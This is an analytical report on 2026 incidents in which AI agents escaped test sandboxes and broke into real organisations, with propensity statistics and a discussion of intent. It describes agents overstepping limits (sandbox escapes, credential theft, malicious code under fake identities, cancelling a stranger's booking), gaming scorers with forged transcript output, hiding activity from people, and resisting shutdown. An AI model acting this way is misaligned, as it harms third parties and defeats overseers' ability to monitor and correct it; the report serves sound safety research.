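Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail because it obtained some of the agents' own records. According to the company's summary, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, staff responding to the intrusion retrieved logs from the hijacked sandbox on Modal that the agents were using as a base. They matched these logs with records from the company's own servers and recovered about 17,600 actions, which they sorted into roughly 6,280 groups.

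The company first tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and finished in hours an analysis it thought would normally take days.

Decoding the agents' messages helped investigators find stolen passwords and keys as well as reconstruct the history. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of these credentials. Investigators found the rest after working out the encryption. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials from the simple search, the rest could still have worked.

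The 17,600 actions often reported as attacks on Hugging Face cover the whole campaign, including the agents' escape from OpenAI's sandbox. By noze's daily figures, about 4,900 of the actions (28%) took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The attack spanned the two and a half days that followed, but the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) describes an agent as being inside for that time before it carried out the 17,600 actions.

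The damage was limited, given how much the agents could reach. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected with the security benchmarks. The agents also read an internal database but did not change it, and network records rule out large-scale copying.

According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its source code, but OpenAI says that agents altered a private code repository and opened a request to merge the change. The request was closed, and nothing from it reached the live site. Hugging Face may have meant that no unauthorised change remained, which would reconcile the two accounts.

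### Surviving removal

Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off the agents' network access. It also fixed both flaws, rebuilt the servers the agents had taken over and replaced the stolen credentials. There is no report that the agents got back in.

This is only modest evidence that defenders can remove such an intruder, because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had already stopped for an unknown reason early on Sunday. The number of recovered actions fell from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. Hugging Face may never have faced a determined attempt to return.

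OpenAI cleaned up the compromised package repository on its own network in early July, but agents began to get back onto the internet through a different flaw a day after its security tests restarted.

On 19 July it happened again in another way. Agents running a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the repository, and used them to create a new administrator login for themselves. OpenAI points out that agents able to create a new login at any time don't need to leave a hidden program behind.

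OpenAI's experience probably exaggerates how hard it is to keep agents out, though, because the company kept starting new agents in the same environment, alongside whatever earlier agents had left there. An intruder removed from a bank's network would have to get back in from outside.

Removing an agent from one network also does not switch it off. During the attack, the models stayed on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them all by ending the runs. The agents had put software on other servers to carry out their commands. Hugging Face wrote of "self-migrating" control systems, and noze of a "self-respawning fleet" on eleven servers, which sound like self-replication, but these phrases describe that software rather than copies of the models.

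None of the public accounts of the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI describes a model copying its own weights out. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the internal model and its close relatives. This was a sensible precaution and doesn't suggest that any weights had left. The evidence that a model can install itself elsewhere still comes from test networks, where researchers told it to do so and provided suitable hardware.

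An agent that ran its own weights on stolen hardware would be much harder to remove, because no company could switch it off and the owner of each machine would have to find and delete the copy there. Such an agent would also need to keep finding powerful graphics processors whose owners didn't notice the load. We can learn little about this from Hugging Face's experience, because OpenAI was supplying the computing power.

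### Banks and hospitals

In the attack on Hugging Face, the way in depended on the company processing files from strangers as part of its business, which is unusual. Hugging Face calls this the point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". The attack therefore does not show that agents could do the same to any organisation. A bank also has to accept some things from outside, such as emails and payment requests, but an agent would have to find a different flaw there.

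The mistakes inside the network are more typical. Banks and hospitals also have shared accounts, forgotten keys and old, overly broad permissions. The Hugging Face attack suggests that an agent that got in could exploit them quickly.

We also hear about this attack because it worked. OpenAI says its agents tried various other attacks that failed. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people using Claude got into only a handful of about thirty targets. One success at a technology company shows that such a break-in is possible, but we can't estimate from it what share of banks the same agents could break into.

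Some organisations are more vulnerable than Hugging Face, which had staff who could set up a large AI model on its own hardware during an emergency and use it to decode the attack. A small hospital probably has no such staff. It might take longer to notice an intruder, and it can't disconnect its servers as freely because doctors need them to treat patients. Even an agent looking only for a test answer could do serious harm there by knocking a system offline, as OpenAI's agents did to OpenAI's own package repository.

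### Physical damage and power grids

To interrupt a city's electricity, an agent that has got into the power company's office network must still reach the systems that control the equipment, work out what those systems do, and give them commands that cause harm before the operators or automatic safety devices step in.

The best public evidence about the technical part is AISI's industrial range. The best models in the first paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps. In April, Mythos Preview also failed to finish, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the industrial ones. As AISI rightly pointed out, this was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. A month later, the newer version finished in three of ten attempts.

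At least one model can carry out a complete attack on a simulated industrial system, starting from inside and with nobody defending it. AISI's range doesn't test what happens when operators notice that something is wrong and take over by hand, as they can in a real plant.

Real incidents add little evidence about how agents would affect infrastructure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did not damage physical equipment in any of their break-ins. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes a campaign in which one person used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. Dragos, an industrial security company, helped investigate a part of the campaign that involved a water utility. The account calls that part "OT-adjacent", which means close to the industrial controls. Because a person ran the campaign, it is better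 evidence of what AI can do for a human attacker than of what an agent would do to a water supply by itself.

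## Propensity: how often agents exceed their limits, and under what conditions

A model that can take over a company's network may rarely try to do so unasked. To measure its propensity, researchers need to know how many runs gave the agent an opportunity to exceed its limits, and in how many it did so. The incidents of 2026 provide a rough count of the runs in which agents exceeded their limits, but the number of runs that gave them the opportunity is much harder to find.

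### Six runs in 141,006

In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which it had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about 4 in 100,000. That rate is low, but most of those runs probably provide no evidence about what Claude does when it has the chance to break in.

Three things had to happen for a run to end in a break-in. The sandbox had to have a live connection to the internet, Claude had to have a reason to use it (usually because its task had stalled), and Claude had to go ahead. The share of runs that end in a break-in is therefore *a* × *b* × *c*, where:

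- *a* is the share of runs with a live connection;
- *b* is the share of those runs in which Claude has a reason to use it;
- *c* is the share of the remaining runs in which Claude goes ahead.

Only *c* is a propensity. Anthropic's count isn't enough to work out *a* or *b*, though both were probably small, since the company meant most of these tests to have no internet access. If 1% of the runs had a live connection (*a*) and a tenth of those stalled (*b*), the six incidents in which Claude broke in would be 4% of the remaining 141 runs (*c*). If only 0.1% had a live connection and the same share of those stalled, the six incidents would be 43% of 14 runs.

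Four of the six offending runs came from one exercise, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share the fictional target's name. If the exercise's designers had picked another name, Anthropic might have found only two offending runs.

### A search of 481 million transcripts

The first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, a single run from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe.

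Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million. The apparent rate had fallen almost 3,000-fold since July, although the number of known break-ins had gone up. It fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, most of which probably offered no opportunity for a break-in, and not because Claude had improved. Dividing by the 9.2 million instead doesn't solve the problem, because a transcript can contain a web address without the agent having a live connection.

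The larger search is better evidence that Anthropic hasn't overlooked many serious break-ins. But Claude did the reviewing, and a monitor built on Claude had mostly missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the agent's claim to be in a simulation. Finding all four known incidents again is also a weak check on the search, because one that catches only 70% of incidents would still catch all four about 24% of the time (0.7^4).

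The count also depends on how serious an incident must be to qualify. In a separate review, Anthropic found agents using various gaps in their sandboxes without compromising any outside system. A researcher measuring how often agents cross any boundary would want to include these cases.

### Anthropic's reconstruction

The most direct way to estimate *c* is to put a model in the tempting situation many times. Anthropic did this with a simulated internet run by an AI system called an auditor. In one scenario, the model had a capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

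In a second scenario, the model worked on ordinary technical tasks, such as software and data engineering, that it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
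| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but in the capture-the-flag task they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than the starting point of a steady improvement. Differences in capability may explain some of this pattern, since a weaker model can fail before it reaches the harmful step.

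The order of the models also changes between the columns, so a single figure for how often a model exceeds its limits would hide large differences between scenarios. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in a third of the security runs but never tried to leave its sandbox in the technical ones. Sonnet 4.6 was among the better models in the first scenario and the worst in the second.

### Why a reconstruction can mislead in either direction

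There are good reasons to think the rates are too high. The auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, so Anthropic expects a fixed environment to produce lower rates. Every task was also impossible within its limits, and nobody knows how often that happens in ordinary use. If it happened in one job in 10,000, and a model exceeded its limits in 30% of those cases, the model would misbehave in 3 jobs out of 100,000, close to the rate in Anthropic's first search. At a million jobs a day, that would still be 30 incidents.

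The models were also right that they were in a simulation. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it called the infrastructure real but took the people for bots or actors. Some of the clues were legitimate, because a language model had written the human messages and they could read that way. Being in a simulation is a weaker excuse for Mythos 5 than for the other models, because it had made similar claims about the real internet.

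But the rates could also be too low. The original incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Anthropic is only now adapting its tests to cover thousands of turns and groups of agents. It warns that models may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it.

A reconstruction can easily miss a problem. For a third scenario, Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, including a message board with notes from other agents. None of the eight models in the table attacked. A company that had tested Mythos 5 only on this scenario could have concluded that the model was safe.

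### Hundreds of copies are not hundreds of observations

More than 90% of the agents active on OpenAI's message board when the Hugging Face attack took off joined it. This figure is less precise than a sample of over 500 agents would suggest, because the agents did not each face the choice alone.

These agents mostly ran the same model and read the same posts. One agent found a way into the company's servers, and others dropped their projects to help. If that agent had failed, or had not told the others, perhaps none of them would have attacked. The result is therefore closer to one observation of a group than to hundreds of observations of individuals.

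Under a standard statistical formula, a group of *n* agents provides about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* - 1)*r*) independent agents, where *r* is the correlation between their choices (0 if they choose independently, 1 if they all do the same thing). For 500 agents, that is about 10 independent agents at a correlation of 0.1 and about 2 at 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation on OpenAI's board. Researchers could measure it by running many separate boards and recording how many agents joined an attack on each.

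Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. When Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, it found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. "CTF" stands for capture the flag, so an agent that saw such an account had some reason to think the company was part of the exercise. The four runs against that company may not have been independent.

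Copies of a model share the same training and prompt even when completely isolated from each other. Running them again measures more precisely what that model does in that exercise, but provides little evidence about other exercises.

### The UK institute's test with open internet access

AISI's August report on its July 2026 incident gives a better basis for calculating rates, because it includes the number of runs for each of the main models. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

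Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models had no such cases in 44 runs combined, but this is limited evidence that any one of them rarely takes such action. If they shared the runs equally, each had about nine, and a model that takes such action a quarter of the time would still have about an 8% chance of nine runs without a case (0.75^9).

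One Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of the incident. It used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. When someone publicly challenged its proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code.

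A maintainer recognised the malicious change and rejected it. A member of the public who was suspicious of one of the agent's files opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it three days later, when the agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour.

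OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain how agents could use the open internet. According to the same report, Sol found a GitHub access token that another company's agent, presumably Mythos 5, had left in public, and used it to look for a way into the simulated network. Sol also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, although the set-up didn't work. The 3% figure is hard to interpret because Sol's one bad run depended partly on the token an earlier agent had left behind.

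### Break-ins by models from Meta, Google and OpenAI

Irregular, which built the exercises in Anthropic's four incidents, also tested models for other companies. In its exercises, models from three more developers got onto the internet and broke into real systems.

OpenAI reports that a fictional target had the same name as a real website. The company's model exploited a basic weakness in the real site, then found credentials and used them there. In a similar case, Meta confirmed that its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Information, a technology news outlet, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the other company's systems.

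Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that it guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini had mistaken the sites for in-scope targets and stopped each time it recognised that the companies were real.

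That is encouraging if Gemini reliably stops. Anthropic was also encouraged when its internal model stopped, but reruns showed that it usually carried on. Adkins's statement doesn't mention any reruns.

These cases are better evidence about the models than about how often test environments fail to contain agents, because the same contractor left the connection open for all four developers. Models from four companies, with different training, all treated a real system as a permitted target in this kind of exercise. But the companies' statements describe the runs that went wrong and don't give the number of agents that had the same opportunity and didn't take it.

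The number of publicly known incidents also depends on whether companies search their transcripts for them, and whether companies or journalists report them. The Information reported Meta's incident before Meta confirmed it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). The Wall Street Journal was the first to report Google's, about four months after it happened.

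### A place on a gym's waiting list

In the Australian case, which happened outside any security test, a man called Andrew asked an assistant running on OpenClaw to book gym classes. It found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed, by several weeks according to the report quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), or by months according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

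Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. The assistant discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. To test this, it cancelled the first person's place on the list, then told Andrew he had moved up to third. The Australian government's cybersecurity agency notes that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the cancellation and that the assistant couldn't undo it (ASD, 2026).

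The harm was tiny, but the case is useful because many of the usual explanations don't apply. Nobody had told the agent to attack anything, and no evaluator had set up the task. Andrew had asked for something the gym's rules didn't offer, and people presumably make requests like that to assistants all the time.

A single case can't support the conclusion in Schneier on Security that AIs will find and exploit any vulnerability that exists. Nobody knows how many other assistants found a class full that month and simply said so, because newspapers would not have covered them.

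### Cheating rates across models

Comparisons between models are more informative when every model faces the same tasks. AISI ran each model 475 times in its study of cheating. Cheating here means taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

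If the 475 runs are treated as independent, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 is harder to attribute to chance, although repeated runs of the same tasks aren't fully independent.

The Decoder quotes AISI's view that cheating is "substantially shaped" by how developers train a model, not just by its raw capability. In the reconstruction, rates of attempting to leave the sandbox ranged from 0% to 70% among Anthropic's own models. That range is consistent with AISI's view, though it doesn't show which part of the training matters. It also means that knowing who developed a model is a poor way to predict how it will behave.

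In AISI's tests, according to The Decoder, the GPT-5 models cheated mostly by attacking other systems and searching the internet, while the Claude models did so by getting around sandbox restrictions.

An average over many tasks can hide very different patterns of behavior. In a test with 25 scenarios and the same number of runs in each, a model with a cheating rate of 8% might cheat occasionally in all of them, or every time in two and never in the rest. The second pattern would be much easier to prevent. AISI's 9.1% for Opus 4.7 also isn't comparable to the 22% in Anthropic's reconstruction, because AISI counted forbidden shortcuts and Anthropic counted severely harmful actions.

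### Which causes have experimental support

The break-ins during security tests tended to combine several conditions: a task the agent couldn't finish, vague limits, a model trained to keep going, and no filters. Because these conditions so often occurred together, researchers can't tell from the incidents how much each one mattered. To find out, they have to change one condition at a time, and they have done so for only some of them.

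Unclear scope has been the easiest condition to test. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions, the model never stopped without a reminder of what was in scope. A reminder usually stopped it, but the effect faded within a few turns. Clear limits therefore help, especially recent ones, but they aren't enough. Mythos 5 still did severe harm in 82% of runs of the capture-the-flag reconstruction, where the scope was stated.

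The evidence on impossible tasks is more indirect. Anthropic's internal model gave up in every rerun once it had permission to end a broken task without penalty. This shows that the permission matters, but not that the impossibility caused the attack. The reconstruction can't show that either, because all of its tasks were impossible. A better test would give a model two versions of one exercise that differ only in whether a legitimate solution exists. AISI's incident suggests that the difference in behaviour would be large but not total. AISI believes near-impossible tasks push agents towards transgression, yet some of its agents misbehaved when their instructions were sufficient to solve the task.

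In one experiment, Anthropic further trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In the simulated Hugging Face scenario, where the ordinary models never attacked, the retrained model attacked in 38% of runs. Cheating during training can therefore make a model more likely to break into systems. However, the experiment deliberately used an extreme concentration of such environments. When Anthropic checked its real training environments in spring 2026, it flagged just over 10% for problems of various kinds, not all of which involved cheating.

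That experiment, however, rewarded cheating rather than persistence. Persistence is a plausible cause, since OpenAI had trained its internal model to be highly persistent, but neither company has reported an experiment that varied persistence alone. Anthropic came close by training two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that reward accepting failure and one without. But the released version, which lacked those tasks, was also trained with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. That penalty might make a model less inclined to ask whether a target is in scope, and comparing the two versions can't separate its effect from that of the missing tasks.

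Anthropic ran a more controlled comparison, starting from a half-trained Mythos 5. After training on more of the tasks that teach it to stay within limits, the model had a median score for biased reasoning of 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4 for the released version. The test measured the model's reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence of how often the model would break into systems.

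The Claude models in these incidents still had their safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the separate filters that block dangerous requests. Switching off the filters let the attacks go ahead but didn't make the models more inclined to attack. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through its current filters and found that they would have stopped all three almost at once, largely because the prompts openly described a hacking exercise.

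That wouldn't help when an agent goes wrong during an innocent-looking job. Claude Code has a filter for such cases that checks each action before the agent takes it. In the replays, it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal model's, possibly because that attack closely resembled an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the filter has instructions to allow.

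## Intent: what it means for an agent and what would count as evidence

A count of how often agents break into other people's systems doesn't explain why they do it. People who ask whether an agent "meant" to do something may have any of three things in mind, and the answers can differ for the same act. Take the invented agent that used an administrator's password to repair a sales report. It may have logged in because:

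- it expected the password to get the report working (task intent);
- it wanted to harm the firm (malice);
- it wanted something that the task did not supply and that it would also pursue in other tasks, such as access to more computers (an independent aim).

None of these requires consciousness. An independent aim can come from training, because "independent" here means only that the aim does not depend on the current task. The agent would bring it to the next task as well.

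### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The law also needs distinctions between an accident and malice. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, has four grades. People cause a harm:

- purposely, if causing it is their aim;
- knowingly, if they are practically certain that it will happen;
- recklessly, if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway;
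- negligently, if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not.

The grade of intent can differ for each result of one act. For example, an agent can get into a server purposely but be only reckless about the customer data on it.

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers on purpose, and many had written that the company was out of scope. Claude Mythos 5's intent is harder to classify. If it actually believed there was a 5% chance that its target was real, as it once wrote, publishing malware was reckless, because a practice exercise can't justify even a small risk of infecting strangers' computers. If it wasn't considering that possibility when it acted, negligence fits better. The assistant that cancelled a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list was testing whether the booking system would allow it. It had reason to think the cancellation might go through, so that looks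 reckless too.

Negligence is awkward to apply to AI because the law compares a defendant with a reasonable person, and nobody has settled what a reasonable agent would notice. Assigning a level of fault to an agent's act doesn't shift blame away from the people who built the agent or gave it the job.

### A formal test

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intent in a way that testers can apply. The basic idea is that an agent intends an effect if it would have acted differently had its action not produced that effect. Their more exact definition is that an agent intended an effect if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same effect.

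In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, he would still want the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew it would burn. Lawyers sometimes call such a foreseen side effect "indirect intent", and this definition does not cover it.

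In the sales report example, suppose the agent values a working report at 10 points and counts the effort of logging in as a loss of 1 point. Logging in is worth 9 points, and leaving the password alone is worth 0. If the report were going to work whatever the agent did, leaving the password alone would be worth 10 points, which is at least as good as the 9 points for logging in. The agent therefore intended to get the report working.

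The login also sends an alert to the administrator's phone. If the alert were certain to go out anyway but the report stayed broken, not using the password would still be worth 0, so the agent did not intend the alert.

In symbols, the agent intended the outcome *O* of its action *a* if there is another action *b* for which

*E*[*U* | *a*] ≤ *E*[*U* | *b*, with *O* guaranteed]

where *U* is the value of the result to the agent and *E* is the average over whatever the agent is unsure about. It matters what the agent believes, because an agent can't intend an effect that it doesn't think it can influence.

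An agent may have several reasons for one act, so Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the reason to act. This matters for the Hugging Face attack because most of the agents had more than one motive. If a tester gave such an agent a full description of the scorer and the agent still attacked, that wouldn't prove it had no interest in the scorer, because it might also be after other agents' records.

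Because testers can't see how much an agent values each outcome, they can instead guarantee an outcome and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted and continued when the user mentioned an apple instead. By this test, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana".

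They also give a case in which the test may go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, GPT-4 hadn't recognised what the instructions were for, or the name of the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

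Edits to an agent's transcript can have the same problem. Telling the sales agent that the report works and that it no longer needs the password changes the outcome, but also draws attention to the password. A careful tester would add a control that mentions the password but leaves the report broken. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition suits a system that adapts consistently to get what it values, and that it is unclear how far language models do this.

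With those precautions, testers could look for all three kinds of intent. To test for task intent, they could repeat the task with the report already working and see whether the agent still logs in. An agent that wants access for its own sake should also look for passwords during unrelated jobs. To test for malice, they could offer two equally easy ways to finish the job, one of which harms somebody, and see whether the agent reliably chooses the harmful one.

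### From a break-in to hostile intent

The argument that the attack on Hugging Face shows hostility runs roughly as follows:

1. The agents broke into Hugging Face.
2. They did so in order to bring something about.
3. They knew that they had no permission.
4. An agent that knowingly wrongs a company is hostile to it.
5. So the agents were hostile to Hugging Face.

The evidence for the first three premises is good. The argument fails at the fourth, which treats knowing about a harm as wanting it. Bob knew he would destroy Alice's car, but he had nothing against Alice.

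The agents' later behavior also fits indifference better than hostility. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall in activity against Hugging Face on 12 July partly to the agents' failure to find anything that would help them fool the scorer. Agents that wanted to hurt the company would have had no reason to lose interest, and these agents had enough access to do much more damage. The fall is only modest evidence, though, because many of the agents had already stopped running.

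The first three premises do imply the weaker conclusion that the agents were willing to wrong a company to get what they were after. An indifferent agent can do as much damage as a hostile one, but unlike a hostile one, it might stop if it had another way to finish the task or permission to give up.

### From a prompt to no intent at all

The opposite argument starts from how agents work:

1. A language model only produces text in response to text.
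2. People supply the agent's goal in the prompt.
3. A system that pursues a goal somebody else gave it intends nothing.
4. So the agent intended nothing.

The third premise is false because an agent can act intentionally toward a goal that someone else chose. A courier delivering a parcel to a customer's address still turns left on purpose. A prompt gave GPT-4 its interest in bananas, and a user gave ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, but both chose steps that they expected to serve those goals. The argument is even weaker for the break-in at Hugging Face, because no prompt from OpenAI mentioned attacking Hugging Face and the instructions ruled out routes to the flag other than the assigned one.

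One useful point in the argument is that when a prompt supplies an agent's goal, the agent's pursuit of that goal is not evidence of an independent aim. This applies to every agent in the replication studies, however skilfully it copied itself.

### Lessons from ape-language research

A subtler doubt is that researchers see intent because they expect to. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who all work at AISI, compare studies of AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

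Research on teaching apes sign language began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically analysed recordings of sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" had 16 signs, but it mostly repeated requests for an orange. Nim may have learned only that signing a lot brought food.

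Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one famous example, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit would solve a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions. In a third, researchers reported that models cheat at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of cheating. But the researchers also counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, and those could have been bad moves.

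A sinister story can also make an ordinary result look alarming. If a model wavers when researchers tell it both to finish a task and to shut down, people may say it is fighting for survival. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way over which of two desserts to recommend.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need controls, but raised two objections. The first was that some studies try to make a model break its rules, and a single failure disproves the claim that it always follows them. That is right, as long as nobody uses the failure to estimate a rate. The second was that the critique treats the artificial set-up of a well-known blackmail experiment as if it had been admitted only in an appendix, when the team that ran the experiment had openly presented it as a stress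 test.

The other objection was to words such as "wants" and "pretends". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone and may behave differently offstage. The researcher replied that the comparison is a reason to use such words, because the character has beliefs and desires even if the actor doesn't share them, and users mostly deal with one character, the default assistant.

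The reply works for task intent, because the characters at Hugging Face had real passwords and it made no difference to the company whether there was an actor behind them. The comparison with an actor is still a reasonable objection to claims of an independent aim, because an aim that disappears when the prompt assigns a different role belonged to that role. To show that a model has a lasting aim, a tester has to find it across many roles and tasks.

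Some of these criticisms don't apply to the 2026 incidents. Nobody wrote a story to tempt OpenAI's agents into attacking Hugging Face, and the targets were real. But OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and the agents prompted one another much as Nim's trainers had prompted him. Nobody outside OpenAI could test its internal model with the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, though Anthropic ran such controls on its own models.

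### Stated reasons, persistence and concealment

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, lists four processes that can produce the same suspicious behaviour. The model may be following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a habit that training rewarded (such as always finishing the task), or pursuing a goal of its own. The strength of evidence for intent depends on how well it distinguishes between these processes.

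An agent's *stated reasons* rarely do so alone, because any of the four could produce the sentence "I need access to finish this". Models also leave reasons out. Summerfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint that often changed their answers, but the models mentioned relying on it in only 20 to 30% of cases. (In another passage, they give this as the share that did *not* mention it.)

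An agent's stated reason is stronger evidence of its intent if it predicts what the agent does next. The reasons OpenAI's agents gave did predict their behavior, because the little customer content they opened at Hugging Face was apparently related to security benchmarks.

Another AI model usually classifies the reasons, because there are millions of words to read. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of model answers with different AI judges and cut-off points, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The counts of motives at Hugging Face could also depend on how the motives were classified.

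Persistence is easy to mistake for determination. Nim was persistent, and OpenAI had trained its internal model to be persistent. Persistence is better evidence of intent when the agent changes its methods while pursuing the same result. Mythos 5's varied attempts to register one account with PyPI are strong evidence of task intent, but not of malice.

The persistence would suggest an independent aim only if it continued after the task was over. Something close to this happened on OpenAI's message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents set up automatic tripwires that went off when they submitted their answers. The tripwires sent information about the scorer back to the board after the agents had stopped running, too late to help the agents that had set them up. These agents seem to have had a general inclination to help their peers, which is the best candidate in any of the 2026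 incidents for an aim that the task did not supply.

Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which AI models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying how people protect one another in human writing, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". A useful control would replace the threatened model with an ordinary backup file. If the models protected the file just as often, solidarity would be a poor explanation.

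*Concealment* looks like the most incriminating evidence, because an agent that hides something must be considering what an observer would think. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands whose recorded output was fake. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST".

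In all the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer and never mentioned humans. They also showed little interest in changing their chains of thought, where they discussed the deception openly. An agent trying to hide from OpenAI's staff would presumably have changed those first. Concealment of this kind is good evidence of task intent, but not of a secret plan against people. It is still deception in the full sense, because the agents knew what they had done.

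The technique would still work on people, since they read the same transcripts. In AISI's July 2026 incident, an agent tried to hide its activity from people. It was still trying to get its code accepted at the time, so task intent can explain the hiding too.

### The shutdown experiments

The most useful evidence of intent is a change in behaviour when testers change the stakes or the instructions. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems, with a message partway through warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. It reported that some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on.

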